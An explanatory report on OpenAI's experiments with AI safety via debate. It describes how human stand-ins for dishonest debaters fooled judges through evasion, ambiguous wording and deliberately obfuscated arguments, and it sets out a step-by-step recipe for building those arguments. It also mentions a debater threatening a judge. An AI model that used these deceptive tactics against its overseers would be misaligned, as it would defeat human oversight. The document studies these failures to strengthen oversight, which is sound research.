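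The team gave up this plan partly because they worried that Mechanical Turk workers, who try to finish tasks as fast as possible, would give poor data even after screening for ability. They also thought that judges might need to talk to the debaters, as the misunderstanding about P and BPP had suggested. But smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate still didn't reliably find the right answer. This suggested a fault in the debates themselves, which was a more serious problem than careless crowd work.

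### More than 90% in ten minutes

Barnes and colleagues then set a new target. Judges should choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The researchers and participants should also feel that anyone defending a dishonest answer is at a fundamental disadvantage. They set the bar this high because, in theory, debate gives honesty a systematic advantage. If honest debaters win only somewhat more often than they lose, their advantage might come from the particular people involved, and a better liar could remove it.

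The new target was also quicker to test. If judges chose correctly 70% of the time without a debate and 80% with one, an experimenter would need roughly 300 independent judgements in each condition for a good chance of detecting the difference. It takes far fewer debates to show that a format falls well short of 90%, because a format with 90% accuracy would produce four or more mistakes in ten debates only about 1% of the time. Confirming success takes longer, since even 29 correct verdicts in a row would only just rule out an accuracy of 90% or less at the usual 5% level.

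The team mostly stopped using outside judges and debaters and tested new rules on one another. They ran some debates and, if dishonest players were winning, described the problem as precisely as they could and changed the rules to address it. If a format worked reliably, they planned to test it with harder questions, more debates and perhaps a bounty for anyone who could break it. They would also count a clear explanation of why debate can't work for some class of questions as a result. The free-text debates never reached the harder tests.

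Barnes and colleagues' writeup doesn't give overall win rates for the free-text debates, the number of debates or judges, or the results of the two planned comparisons. Without these figures, readers can't tell how badly free text failed. If judges were right 40% of the time before a debate and 80% after it, for example, debate would have helped them a great deal and still missed the target. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what they had done, and described it as fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models. The same people also often designed the rules, played the game and decided what had gone wrong.

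The trials are better evidence about the ways debate can fail. A single transcript can show that a dishonest tactic exists and that the rules don't stop it, but not how often the tactic would succeed against a well-prepared opponent or whether AI systems would learn to use it. The team also assumed that judges would follow their instructions. Barnes told Filan that a debater might instead persuade the judge to ignore them, for example by saying that the judge will suffer horribly for choosing the other side. She thought this needed more attention.

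### Questions from *Thinking Physics*

The researchers tried several subjects, including questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge could see only in short quotations. They settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems that need little calculation. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it is floating in water. The question is whether the water level will fall, rise or stay the same when the ice melts.

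When a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts, the water level stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills the space that the cube took up below the surface. This explanation is short, but a person who has never thought about displacement can't easily tell it from a wrong one. Barnes and colleagues wanted problems that were difficult in this way. A judge can learn a missing fact from a quotation, but these problems also required reasoning with unfamiliar concepts.

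The experimenters looked for questions that careful judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right. They also had to understand each problem well enough themselves to tell which claims in a debate were true. They avoided questions that one simple insight could settle, because they wanted to study arguments with several parts. They also avoided formal mathematics, where they were fairly confident that debate would work.

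A question about a slinky, the coiled spring sold as a toy, failed another of Barnes and colleagues' criteria. Slinkies behave in counterintuitive ways, and although videos clearly show what happens, neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. An honest debater could appeal to the video but could not give reasons for the judge to examine. The experimenters didn't expect or require debate to work in such cases.

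The researchers also required each question to have one clearly right answer, but several promising questions turned out not to. They discovered this while preparing the dishonest side, when they found a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer. A dishonest win on an ambiguous question may only mean that the question was badly written. They hoped to fix most of these questions by changing the setup.

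The team chose questions that made the 90% target harder to reach. They wanted "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", because a simple failure is easier to diagnose. Their results therefore don't measure how often debate would fail on an ordinary sample of questions.

### How dishonest debaters escaped

In the cat-or-dog game, each objection moved the argument to a smaller part of the picture. The physics debates had no similar way to keep a dishonest debater on one point. Dishonest debaters often ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or called them too vague to answer.

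In one exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the ice melted if the ice's density varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, then demanded that the honest debater explain why two cases with different densities had the same answer. Whether the overall density stays constant makes no difference, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water however its density varies. But the request for clarification sounds reasonable, so a judge who doesn't know this can't tell whether the debater is being careful or stalling.

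The counter-question also helped the dishonest debater take control of what Barnes and colleagues called the "narrative flow". If the honest debater answered it, the original question got lost, but if they repeated the original question instead, they seemed to be dodging one themselves. With many short messages to read, judges found it hard to remember which objections the debaters had already addressed. Debaters often repeated slightly different versions of their most persuasive point instead of focusing on a disagreement.

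Filan asked Barnes whether this was just a limit of human comprehension that a cleverer judge would not have. She thought cleverness alone would not solve the problem. If two physicists each claim to have found a flaw in the other's argument, even a careful reader who knows no physics can't tell which claim to investigate. The debaters know which flaw is real, but the judge has no way to use that knowledge in a free-text debate. Better readers would probably keep track of more objections, but they would still have to guess which one to pursue.

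Some dishonest arguments contained no false statement for the honest debater to single out. The dishonest debater broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were true but misleading. In the ice cube problem, for example, a dishonest debater might say that part of the cube's underwater volume is air, which escapes when the ice melts. Both claims can be true, but they suggest that the water level must fall. They draw the judge's attention to the lost air and away from the ice above the surface, which also melts and makes up the difference. The honest debater has to persuade the judge to think about weight instead, which is harder than correcting a false statement.

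This was one reason it mattered who set the terms of the debate. The honest side seemed to do worse when the dishonest debater had already made a compelling case and the honest debater could only attack it. In the theory of debate, an attack should be enough, because one real flaw defeats an argument. But Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that judges might find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. A judge who has heard only one full explanation of the ice cube may likewise keep believing it after hearing a valid objection.

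Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, worried about the same imbalance between attack and defence because it was already familiar from policy debate, an American form of competitive debating. The team also worried that speaking first or last might give an advantage. They decided that both debaters should write at the same time, make a positive case, and be able to attack the other's. They also tried formal styles of argument, precommitment, and rules that turned one disputed claim into the subject of the next round. When these formats tied dishonest debaters to a particular claim, the debaters often escaped by changing what they said it meant.

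## Structured debates and cross-examination

In free-text debates, a dishonest debater could usually steer the discussion away from the weak part of their argument. OpenAI's team replaced the open exchange with fixed rounds, each about one claim and one objection to it. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest of these disputes. The new format exposed a different weakness, the ambiguity of short statements. The team tried to address this by letting debaters question earlier copies of their opponents.

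### The rules, round by round

At the start of a round, one player is defending a claim and the other is defending an objection to it. In the rules that Barnes and colleagues considered most promising after their 2019 trials, the round then runs as follows:

1. Both players write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four supporting claims. These claims and the statement they support may take up 250 characters in total, or roughly forty words.
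2. Each player reads the other's argument and writes objections to it, again at the same time and with a limit of 250 characters. An objection can concern a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each player concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. If there is a challenged objection, it becomes the subject of a new round. If there are several, only one goes forward. A depth limit, which falls by one each round, keeps this from going on forever.
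5. When no challenged objection remains or the depth limit reaches zero, the judge decides whether the claim in the final round is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. The winner of that round wins the debate.

Step 4, called recursion, is meant to do in ordinary language what halving the range does in the prime-counting debate. If every claim rested on four others, five levels of argument would end in 1,024 claims, and the judge would follow a single path down to one of them. The path has to lead to the error, so it matters who chooses the objection for the next round. The team had not settled who should choose and, to be cautious, let the dishonest player do it.

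The judge may look back at earlier rounds for context. To save characters, players can number a piece of text and refer to it by its number. The judge can trust that these references are accurate.

Under the instructions, the judge must assume that at least one player is perfectly honest. A player caught in a lie should therefore lose, and the judge can accept anything both players agree on as true. This is easier than weighing two whole arguments against each other. The assumption may be false, because both players can lie. Honesty is still the best strategy if it usually beats any lie, but Barnes and colleagues were less sure about training, which may begin with two dishonest players. If the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a model gains nothing by lying a little less and may never learn to play honestly.

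They were also fairly sure that one of their instructions was wrong. It told the judge that when a debate ends early because the players conceded all the objections, each objection would probably have held up. But a dishonest player with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success, and an honest player may concede a bad objection because disputing it is risky. If the honest player would win 95% of the time after conceding and 90% of the time after a new round about the objection, conceding is the better move even though the objection is probably invalid.

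### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate that any judge could settle by counting. The dishonest player claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest player correctly objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

The error is in the lower half of the range, so the second round is about the numbers up to 10. The dishonest player claims that five of them are prime, and the honest player says four. The dishonest player supports this claim partly by saying that there are two primes "between 5 and 10", which is true only if 5 is counted along with 7.

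Before writing any objections, the honest player asks what the phrase means in terms of "<", ">" and "=". This exchange takes place outside the main debate, and the judge doesn't see it unless a player quotes it later. The dishonest player answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits that definition, so in the third and last round the honest player objects that there is one prime between 5 and 10. The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10.

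The other definition would not have helped the dishonest player. If the range includes 5, it contains two primes, but 5 is also one of the three primes up to 5. The dishonest player would have counted 5 twice to reach a total of five, and the honest player could have objected that the supporting claims don't add up to the main one.

### The iceberg and its displacement

Many phrases in the physics debates were harder to define than the word "between." Recursion separates a short claim from the argument around it, and without that context the claim can mean different things. Barnes and colleagues couldn't simply tell the judge to rule against anyone who made ambiguous statements, because with so few characters the honest player had to make them too.

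The exploit works like this. A dishonest player wants to establish a false conclusion Y and makes two claims:

- X is true.
- If X is true, then Y is true.

A dishonest player can argue for Y by claiming that X is true and that Y follows from X, where X has two reasonable meanings. In its weak sense, X is true but doesn't imply Y. In its strong sense, X implies Y but is false. If the opponent challenges the first claim, the dishonest player claims to have meant the weak sense, and if the opponent challenges the second, the strong one. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

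One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest player argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside, but "its" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together.

Suppose the iceberg consists of 80 cubic centimetres of ice, which weighs about 72 grams, and a 20-cubic-centimetre air bubble below the waterline. To float, it must displace 72 grams of water, or 72 cubic centimetres. At first the bubble accounts for 20 of these and the ice for 52. Once the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks lower until the ice displaces all 72 by itself. The total displacement is unchanged, so no water spills.

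If the honest player attacks the claim that the displacement increases, the dishonest player can say they meant the ice's displacement, which does increase. If the honest player attacks the claim that the water spills over, the dishonest player can say they meant the whole iceberg's displacement, and the tub would overflow if that increased. Explaining this switch to the judge didn't work reliably in practice. The honest player had to describe, in very few words, how the same phrase was used in an earlier round to someone new to the subject.

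The phrase has other possible meanings. Barnes and colleagues point out that an iceberg also displaces air, and that "weight" can mean either mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the air's buoyancy. When a phrase has only two meanings, the honest player can ask which one the opponent intends. The problem becomes serious when the debate is too short to rule out every alternative, because the dishonest player can then always use one that hasn't been ruled out. The team expected this to get much worse with subjects less familiar than volume and displacement.

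### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She told Filan that she gave this up because there are too many possible lines of argument to list, especially when an opponent is looking for questions the list doesn't cover. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking the question to a version of the debater that doesn't have the later information.

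This became cross-examination. A computer can save a copy of an AI model at any moment, so the rules define what a statement means by how its author would have explained it just after writing it:

1. A debater makes a statement, and the system saves a copy of the debater at that point.
2. The debate continues, and the opponent comes to suspect that the debater is changing the statement's meaning.
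3. The opponent writes the saved copy a question of up to 200 characters. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debaters are now disputing.
4. The copy replies in up to 200 characters.
5. The opponent may ask several times, perhaps ten, and can quote one of the exchanges to the judge in place of an argument.

In the iceberg debate, the honest player can ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. Unlike the live debater, the copy doesn't know which meaning is convenient at the moment. If it usually says the ice alone, the honest player attacks the step from the ice's displacement to the spilling water, since the tub would overflow only if the total displacement of ice and air rose. If it usually includes the air, the honest player attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air has escaped instead of sinking.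 If its answers vary, it will contradict itself after a few questions, and the honest player can show the judge the contradiction.

The copy could also refuse to choose. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest player could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the evasive answer to the judge. A debater whose copy won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later. But they thought a dishonest debater might still get around the rule by mixing evasive and inconsistent answers.

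Cross-examination lets the honest player ask for clarification, establish what both debaters agree on before the main argument begins, and make an opponent take a position on a question the opponent would rather avoid. It takes little of the judge's time, because most of the questions never appear in the transcript.

A reader of the later update by Barnes and Christiano asked why the debaters couldn't each write out a full argument at the start and let the opponent quote from it. The reply was that this works only when the whole argument is short enough to write down. Cross-examination is meant to hold debaters to an argument far too long to write out.

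### From PSPACE to NEXP

In the abstract game of *AI safety via debate*, optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It can't solve problems outside that class, because a program can solve any such game by trying every sequence of moves and backtracking, which needs only about as much memory as the transcript.

Barnes and colleagues connect this limit to ambiguity with the example of a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps. Its state at any moment (everything in the computer's memory) is longer than the whole debate transcript. The dishonest debater claims a wrong final state and describes the states at the start, midpoint and end.

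If these descriptions were complete, the debaters could keep halving the computation until one step was left, as they do with the range of primes. But they only have room to summarize each state. After a round or two, the summary of the midpoint may fit a huge number of complete states that are consistent with the beginning and a huge number that are consistent with the end, but none that are consistent with both. Whichever half the honest debater attacks, the dishonest debater can pick a midpoint that makes that half correct.

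With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for any single bit of any state. The copy doesn't know which half is in dispute. If it answers consistently, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to the complete history of the computation without writing it down. That history must contain a wrong step, so the honest debater can choose the half that contains it each time, and after about *n* rounds the debaters are disputing one step that involves only a few bits.

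If the dishonest debater then stands by the bits in that history, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If they change a bit, the honest debater asks the early copy for that bit. As long as the copy gives its original answer more than half the time, asking it a few times will very probably produce a quotation that contradicts the new claim.

According to Barnes and colleagues, this addition lets debate handle problems in NEXP. A yes-or-no problem is in NEXP if every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains everything in PSPACE, and theorists believe it is larger. The backtracking program no longer works because a copy with no information about which branch of the debate it is in must give the same answer in all of them, so the program can't treat the branches separately.

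Like the PSPACE result, this one requires debaters with unlimited computing power. The copies must know nothing about the later debate and must not communicate with one another. The honest debater must also know how the dishonest one's copies would answer, or at least how often they would give each answer. The team justified the last assumption by saying the debaters are copies of the same model and so know the same things.

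One reader objected that if two copies of a player had separate puzzles to solve, neither would know what the other had worked out. The intended solution was for the debaters to share their internal computations as well as their training, as if one model were consulted twice, though the reply expressed considerable uncertainty about such details. Barnes told Filan that nobody should expect real models to solve arbitrary problems in NEXP. The hope was that a model might have shortcuts for some questions that people could otherwise answer only by an impossibly long procedure. Even under the new rules, a model with limited computing power may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument.

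Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use "cross-examination" in a different sense. One debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a single wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. They show that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For a computation with a million logic gates, their bound is about 23 bits. This version needs no saved copies of a debater, but it assumes all-powerful debaters and a transcript of plain bits, each with a clear meaning, so it doesn't address the ambiguity of ordinary language.

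### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team needed rules that would create similar incentives. The simpler substitute was backtracking. If a debater answers a question in a way the opponent didn't expect, the debate returns to the round in which the disputed statement appeared. The debater confirms how they will answer that question from then on, and both players continue from that round, free to make different moves.

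If a debate ends without another surprise, each player could predict the other's answers, which has the same effect as committing to the answers in advance. But a losing player could ask to go back again and again, and the debate might then take exponentially long, so backtracking depends on good faith. The players must also tell each other honestly what they mean, or they will keep being surprised. Barnes and colleagues thought it reasonable to ask for this much cooperation, since an AI system would use real copies.

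Their other substitute used teams of two and did not rely on good faith:

1. Debaters A and B each have a partner, and both partners leave the room.
2. A and B debate. They can write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see.
3. If A suspects that B has changed the meaning of an earlier statement, A issues a challenge.
4. B's partner reads the debate and the notes only up to the earlier statement, then answers A's question about it.
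5. A's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from B's partner. If the guess is right, A's team wins.

If B has been honest, the two answers should look alike and A's partner can only guess, but if B has adapted the answer to the later argument, the difference should reveal that. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they published it, so their practical experience with cross-examination presumably came from backtracking.

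Readers soon found faults in the team version. A blind guess is right half the time, so a debater who expects to lose should always challenge, which one reader called a fatal flaw. A challenge also lets A's partner see the whole debate while B's partner sees only part of it, which could be a reason to challenge even without any suspicion. Another reader said that B's partner might predict how the debate would go and choose an answer to match B's.

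The same discussion produced a simpler proposal, in which A asks a yes-or-no question and wins if B and B's partner disagree. But A could ask something so obscure that two honest partners might well answer differently, and a dishonest pair could agree to always say "yes".

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had described a version of cross-examination with no guessing, in which a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the questions about that statement. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes, because a teammate who doesn't know what they meant may contradict them. Barnes and Christiano don't report how well this worked.

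### New rules in 2020

Barnes and Christiano list several other changes from the same year, each a response to a particular exploit or flaw.

The first targeted the true but misleading claims that dishonest debaters had used in free text. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument. The new rules add a question to each round about which answer its claims really support, and the honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round. For instance, if the dishonest debater makes true statements about the air in a melting ice cube, the debate can turn to whether those statements mean that the water level will fall.

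The team also changed the judge's task from deciding whether a claim was true to deciding which debater's answer to a question was better. Some claims, such as "The King of France is bald," are neither clearly true nor clearly false, in this case because France has no king. Each side broke its question into subquestions with answers, and the other side could propose different answers to them.

Another change concerned who chooses the subject of the next round. If the rules pick a debater at random each time, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it is chosen, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can decide. Barnes told Filan that a forced draw worried the team as much as a dishonest win, since debates that always end in draws are useless.

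The solution was to require a debater to give up a small part of their score to decide what comes next. At the end of a round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose.

Suppose a debater gets 100 points for winning and spends 5 on each choice. An honest debater who needs six choices to reach the error in the dishonest argument spends 30 points and gets 100. A dishonest debater can also spend points, but loses them because the honest argument has no error to find. The scheme therefore uses the debaters' own knowledge of which argument is flawed, and it works only if the honest debater has that knowledge.

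Debates about probabilities required a different way of scoring. Suppose the honest answer is that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest answer will look better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time, so a debater trained to win as often as possible will learn to exaggerate.

Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating the probability they really believe. Their rule measures how much the outcome favors one debater's probabilities over the other's. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater in this example gains ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.98), or about 0.02 points, when the claim is true. When it is false, the dishonest debater loses ln(0.02 ÷ 0.0001), or about 5.3 points. The average is

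0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09,

so exaggeration loses points over many debates even though it wins 98% of them. The debaters have to aim for the highest expected score instead of the most wins.

The rules also have debaters take the opponent's earlier answers as given when they answer the next question, so that they can respond to claims that depend on each other. A dishonest debater may argue that A and B are both true and together refute the honest answer. The honest debater may be confident that A and B can't both be true but not know which one is false. Giving each a 50% chance doesn't express this, because two independent claims with those probabilities would both be true a quarter of the time. Under the rule, the honest debater says that A has a 50% chance of being true and that, if A is true, B has no chance.

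For the experiments with people, the team added a "question-definer", who answered debaters' questions about what the original problem meant. This kept the debates from turning into disputes about wording. The question-definer knew no more physics than the judge, did not see the debate and did not know the solution. The team had also gone back to outside judges, recruited through the online service Positly, but found many of them inattentive or poor at critical reasoning. It then required judges to answer all five questions in a reasoning test correctly and to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

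### Did the rules help?

The evidence that the new rules helped is thin. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. Barnes and Christiano described their changes as fixes for the problems they had found. Neither writeup reports how often the honest side won structured debates, or compares free text with the new rules on the same questions. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell whether judges came closer to the 90% target.

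The arguments for the rules are stronger than the data. A reader can check without an experiment that the payment rule and the scoring rule change what a debater gains from a given exploit. Whether people can use the full set of rules well, or whether blocking one exploit creates another, is harder to know. In 2021 Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right point, and that she was most pleased with cross-examination. These are the impressions of someone who helped design the rules, though she also openly discussed the problem they had failed to fix.

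Barnes and colleagues had a theoretical worry about cross-examination. A dishonest debater needs its copies to give answers that agree with each other but that the opponent can't predict, and the opponent is another copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move. If one team has a way of settling on rock, the other can work this out and play paper. Barnes and colleagues thought that the game had no equilibrium, in which case training might never converge as the original proposal requires.

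Some readers doubted the goal of the rules. One feared that training on debates would produce systems good at convincing people of answers, right or wrong, and that the problem would appear only on questions whose answers nobody could check. Another shared the worry but thought it was a question about human psychology that only many more debates could answer.

Another objection was that some questions have no right answer because they contain a vague word. People settled "Are viruses alive?", for example, mainly by learning the details and no longer insisting on a yes or no. A debate judge could call such a question a tie. A tie is less useful when the question is which of two actions is right, because someone still has to choose.

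## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Structured rounds and cross-examination were meant to stop dishonest players from changing the subject or redefining their words. They didn't help an honest player who knew an argument was wrong but couldn't find the error, and so couldn't steer the debate towards it.

By one account, the problem came to light when one person was playing both sides of a physics debate. They knew that an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, was wrong, but couldn't say which step was at fault. In their writeup of the 2019 trials, Barnes and colleagues said the next problem to work on was arguments too "big" for either debater to understand. Under their rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't exhibit a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win by making up a very large argument with a small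 flaw that nobody found.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of questions in which the dishonest answers at one level together support the dishonest answer above them. In one tree, "yes" answers to two subquestions lead to the conclusion "It speeds up". Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every question. Near the top of each tree, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake.

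The people running the project were the ones who found these flaws hard to locate. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried, the answer was "not systematically". Barnes and Christiano don't report how many debates the tactic won. They also saw the tactic in free-text debates, but it was less clear that it helped there, because a dishonest debater had so many other tricks available. Irving and others had pointed out years before that, in theory, the best play might require more computation than the debaters have. The new observation was that people could often create this situation in ordinary language.

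### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano call these arguments "obfuscated". They have four features:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search will probably miss those steps.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

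A correct argument can look the same to the judge as one with a hidden flaw. It may also be very large, and a few errors would ruin it too. The dishonest debater can claim that it contains an error somewhere without saying where. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls probably sound and the other calls probably flawed.

The honest debater could escape by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw in the honest argument. Obfuscation works only when this defence fails. It can fail because the claim is untrue, because the honest debater doesn't know whether it is true, or because they know it from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to convey to a layperson in a debate.

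Suppose every claim in an argument rests on two others, the tree is ten levels deep, and exactly one of its 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves is false. A debater who knows where the error is can reach it in ten choices, but one who chooses at random reaches it with probability (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If the judge decides each debate on its last claim, the dishonest side beats the random chooser in an average of 1,023 out of 1,024 debates. With ten more levels, the chance of reaching the error at random falls to about one in a million.

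### A recipe for building one

The method that Barnes and Christiano describe works for any answer, true or false:

1. Choose a subclaim related to the question. It should probably be true if your answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Check that the subclaim has enough substance to support your answer if everyone accepts it.
3. Check that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
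4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that your answer follows from it.
5. Defend each of these two claims in the same way, and keep going.

Eventually, a debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims that they are allowed to treat as true. With enough of these claims, the debater can easily defend a false conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Let *F* be the false conclusion "Bali is in Europe", and let *A* be the claim that a certain digit of π, far beyond any yet computed, is even. The dishonest debater claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody can tell which. If the digit is even, *A* is true but does not imply *F*. If the digit is odd, *A* is false, and it does imply *F* because in formal logic a false statement implies anything.

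The debater now defends each claim with another proposition that has a 50% chance of being true, *B* for the first and *C* for the second. In the table, ⇒ means "implies".

| What is true | The only false claim of the four |
|---|---|
| *A* is false, *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is false, *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is true, *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* is true, *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

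Each row has a probability of one quarter. Every further split turns a true claim into two true claims and a false claim into one true and one false, so splitting a false claim through ten levels produces 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge would reject a digit of π as evidence about geography, so the recipe for real debates requires subclaims that are relevant and sound honest.

### Does RSA-2048 have prime factors?

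Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published its factors. The question is whether the number is prime. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The debater then proves that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite, first by proving a lemma and then by showing that the lemma implies this.

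The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X* and none larger than *X*. They choose *X* so that both claims seem about equally likely. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but not which one. Someone who could reliably pick the false claim in every round would narrow the range until they found a factor, and no known method can find one in a reasonable time.

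The example needs a small correction if taken literally. RSA-2048 has one prime factor below its square root and one above, so for any *X*, the honest debater can name a false claim. The difficulty returns if the dishonest debater claims only that there is no prime factor up to the square root, which would imply that the number is prime, and splits that range instead.

The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint and say that one of the two steps in the primality proof must be wrong, but that they don't know which. Both arguments eventually lead to a small claim that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. This claim is always correct in the honest argument, and it is correct in the dishonest argument except in the rare debate that lands on a factor.

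Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence for it, whereas failing to find a factor means little. A judge could also learn to reject arguments like the dishonest one. A reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof, which seems reasonable for a short proof. The physics arguments worried Barnes and Christiano more because the honest and dishonest versions looked alike.

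### Honest arguments are long too

A judge can't solve this problem by distrusting every long argument in which each step has to be right, because honest debaters need such arguments too. An expert may see the answer to a physics problem quickly because they have solved many like it. In a debate, they have to justify that intuition to a layperson or do without it, and either way the argument gets longer. The judge also can't require an argument to follow the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, because honest arguments often don't.

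Barnes and Christiano published two partial honest trees for comparison. They wrote out less than half of each tree, and each already had around 30 questions. The largest disagreement between the debaters at a leaf was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

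Small differences like these matter because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If an argument has 30 independent steps, all of them necessary, and each is 96% likely to be right, the whole argument is only about 29% likely to be right (0.96³⁰). At 99% a step, the figure is about 74%. A dishonest debater can therefore accept every step as very likely and still deny the conclusion. To settle the dispute at one leaf, the judge would have to tell a claim that is certain from one that is 96% likely.

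One of the honest trees, for a problem called "Three bergs", also shows how hard it is to write such an argument. It had more than 20 questions, and only one branch had reached a leaf. If the judge had ruled on one of the questions, the honest debater would probably have lost because they had no suitable Wikipedia quotation. They would have had to rewrite that part in terms of all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the air.

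A reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The person who replied called this the obvious next step but doubted it would work. A physicist may distrust an argument because approaching the problem that way "feels" messy, and may have no reason a judge can examine. A flawed argument can succeed without fooling the other expert if that expert can't explain the flaw to the judge.

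### What limited computing power changes

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a real model's shortcuts would make up for its limits, so that debaters would need to unpack only the disputed parts of an argument.

They came to think this hope was too optimistic. A concept that helps a model reach an answer may not help it find the error in an argument built in a completely different way. If neither debater can find the error, the judge can trust only what the debaters have the resources to check. In the complexity analogy, this is the drop to MA, where a fast randomised checker verifies one short proof. MA is very close to NP, the class for a single debater with no opponent, so the opponent adds almost nothing.

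A debate can still establish a conclusion if the argument is small enough that a random search would find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. Barnes and Christiano believed the arguments for many important decisions are neither small nor robust enough. They thought experts are justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can defend at that level with an argument a layperson can check step by step.

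Some knowledge may have no such argument. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked on all its training data. A judge would have to go through the data to check that it did. Barnes and Christiano suggested investigating ways to trust what a model learns from data directly, and thought theory or machine-learning experiments would be more useful for this than experiments with people.

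They believed that iterated amplification had the same weakness, even though it has no dishonest opponent. Its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a division of a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. The overseer sees a reasonable division and a set of answers, and can't always tell whether they are good without expanding the whole tree of subquestions. This short explanation appeared in a discussion below the post, with a promise of a longer one, which a later reader looked for and couldn't find.

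### Writing out the argument or estimating its weak points

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, published in 2023, avoids the problem by giving up recursion. The debaters write out the complete argument, so an honest debater never has to search through steps that nobody has written down. The honest debater does little more work than it would need to solve the problem alone, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. In the paper's example of a legal contract, a person would see only a small number of sentences, however long the contract is. The guarantees also hold when human judgements vary at random. However, the debaters need a full argument that people could check, and they may not have one for the problems that made recursion attractive.

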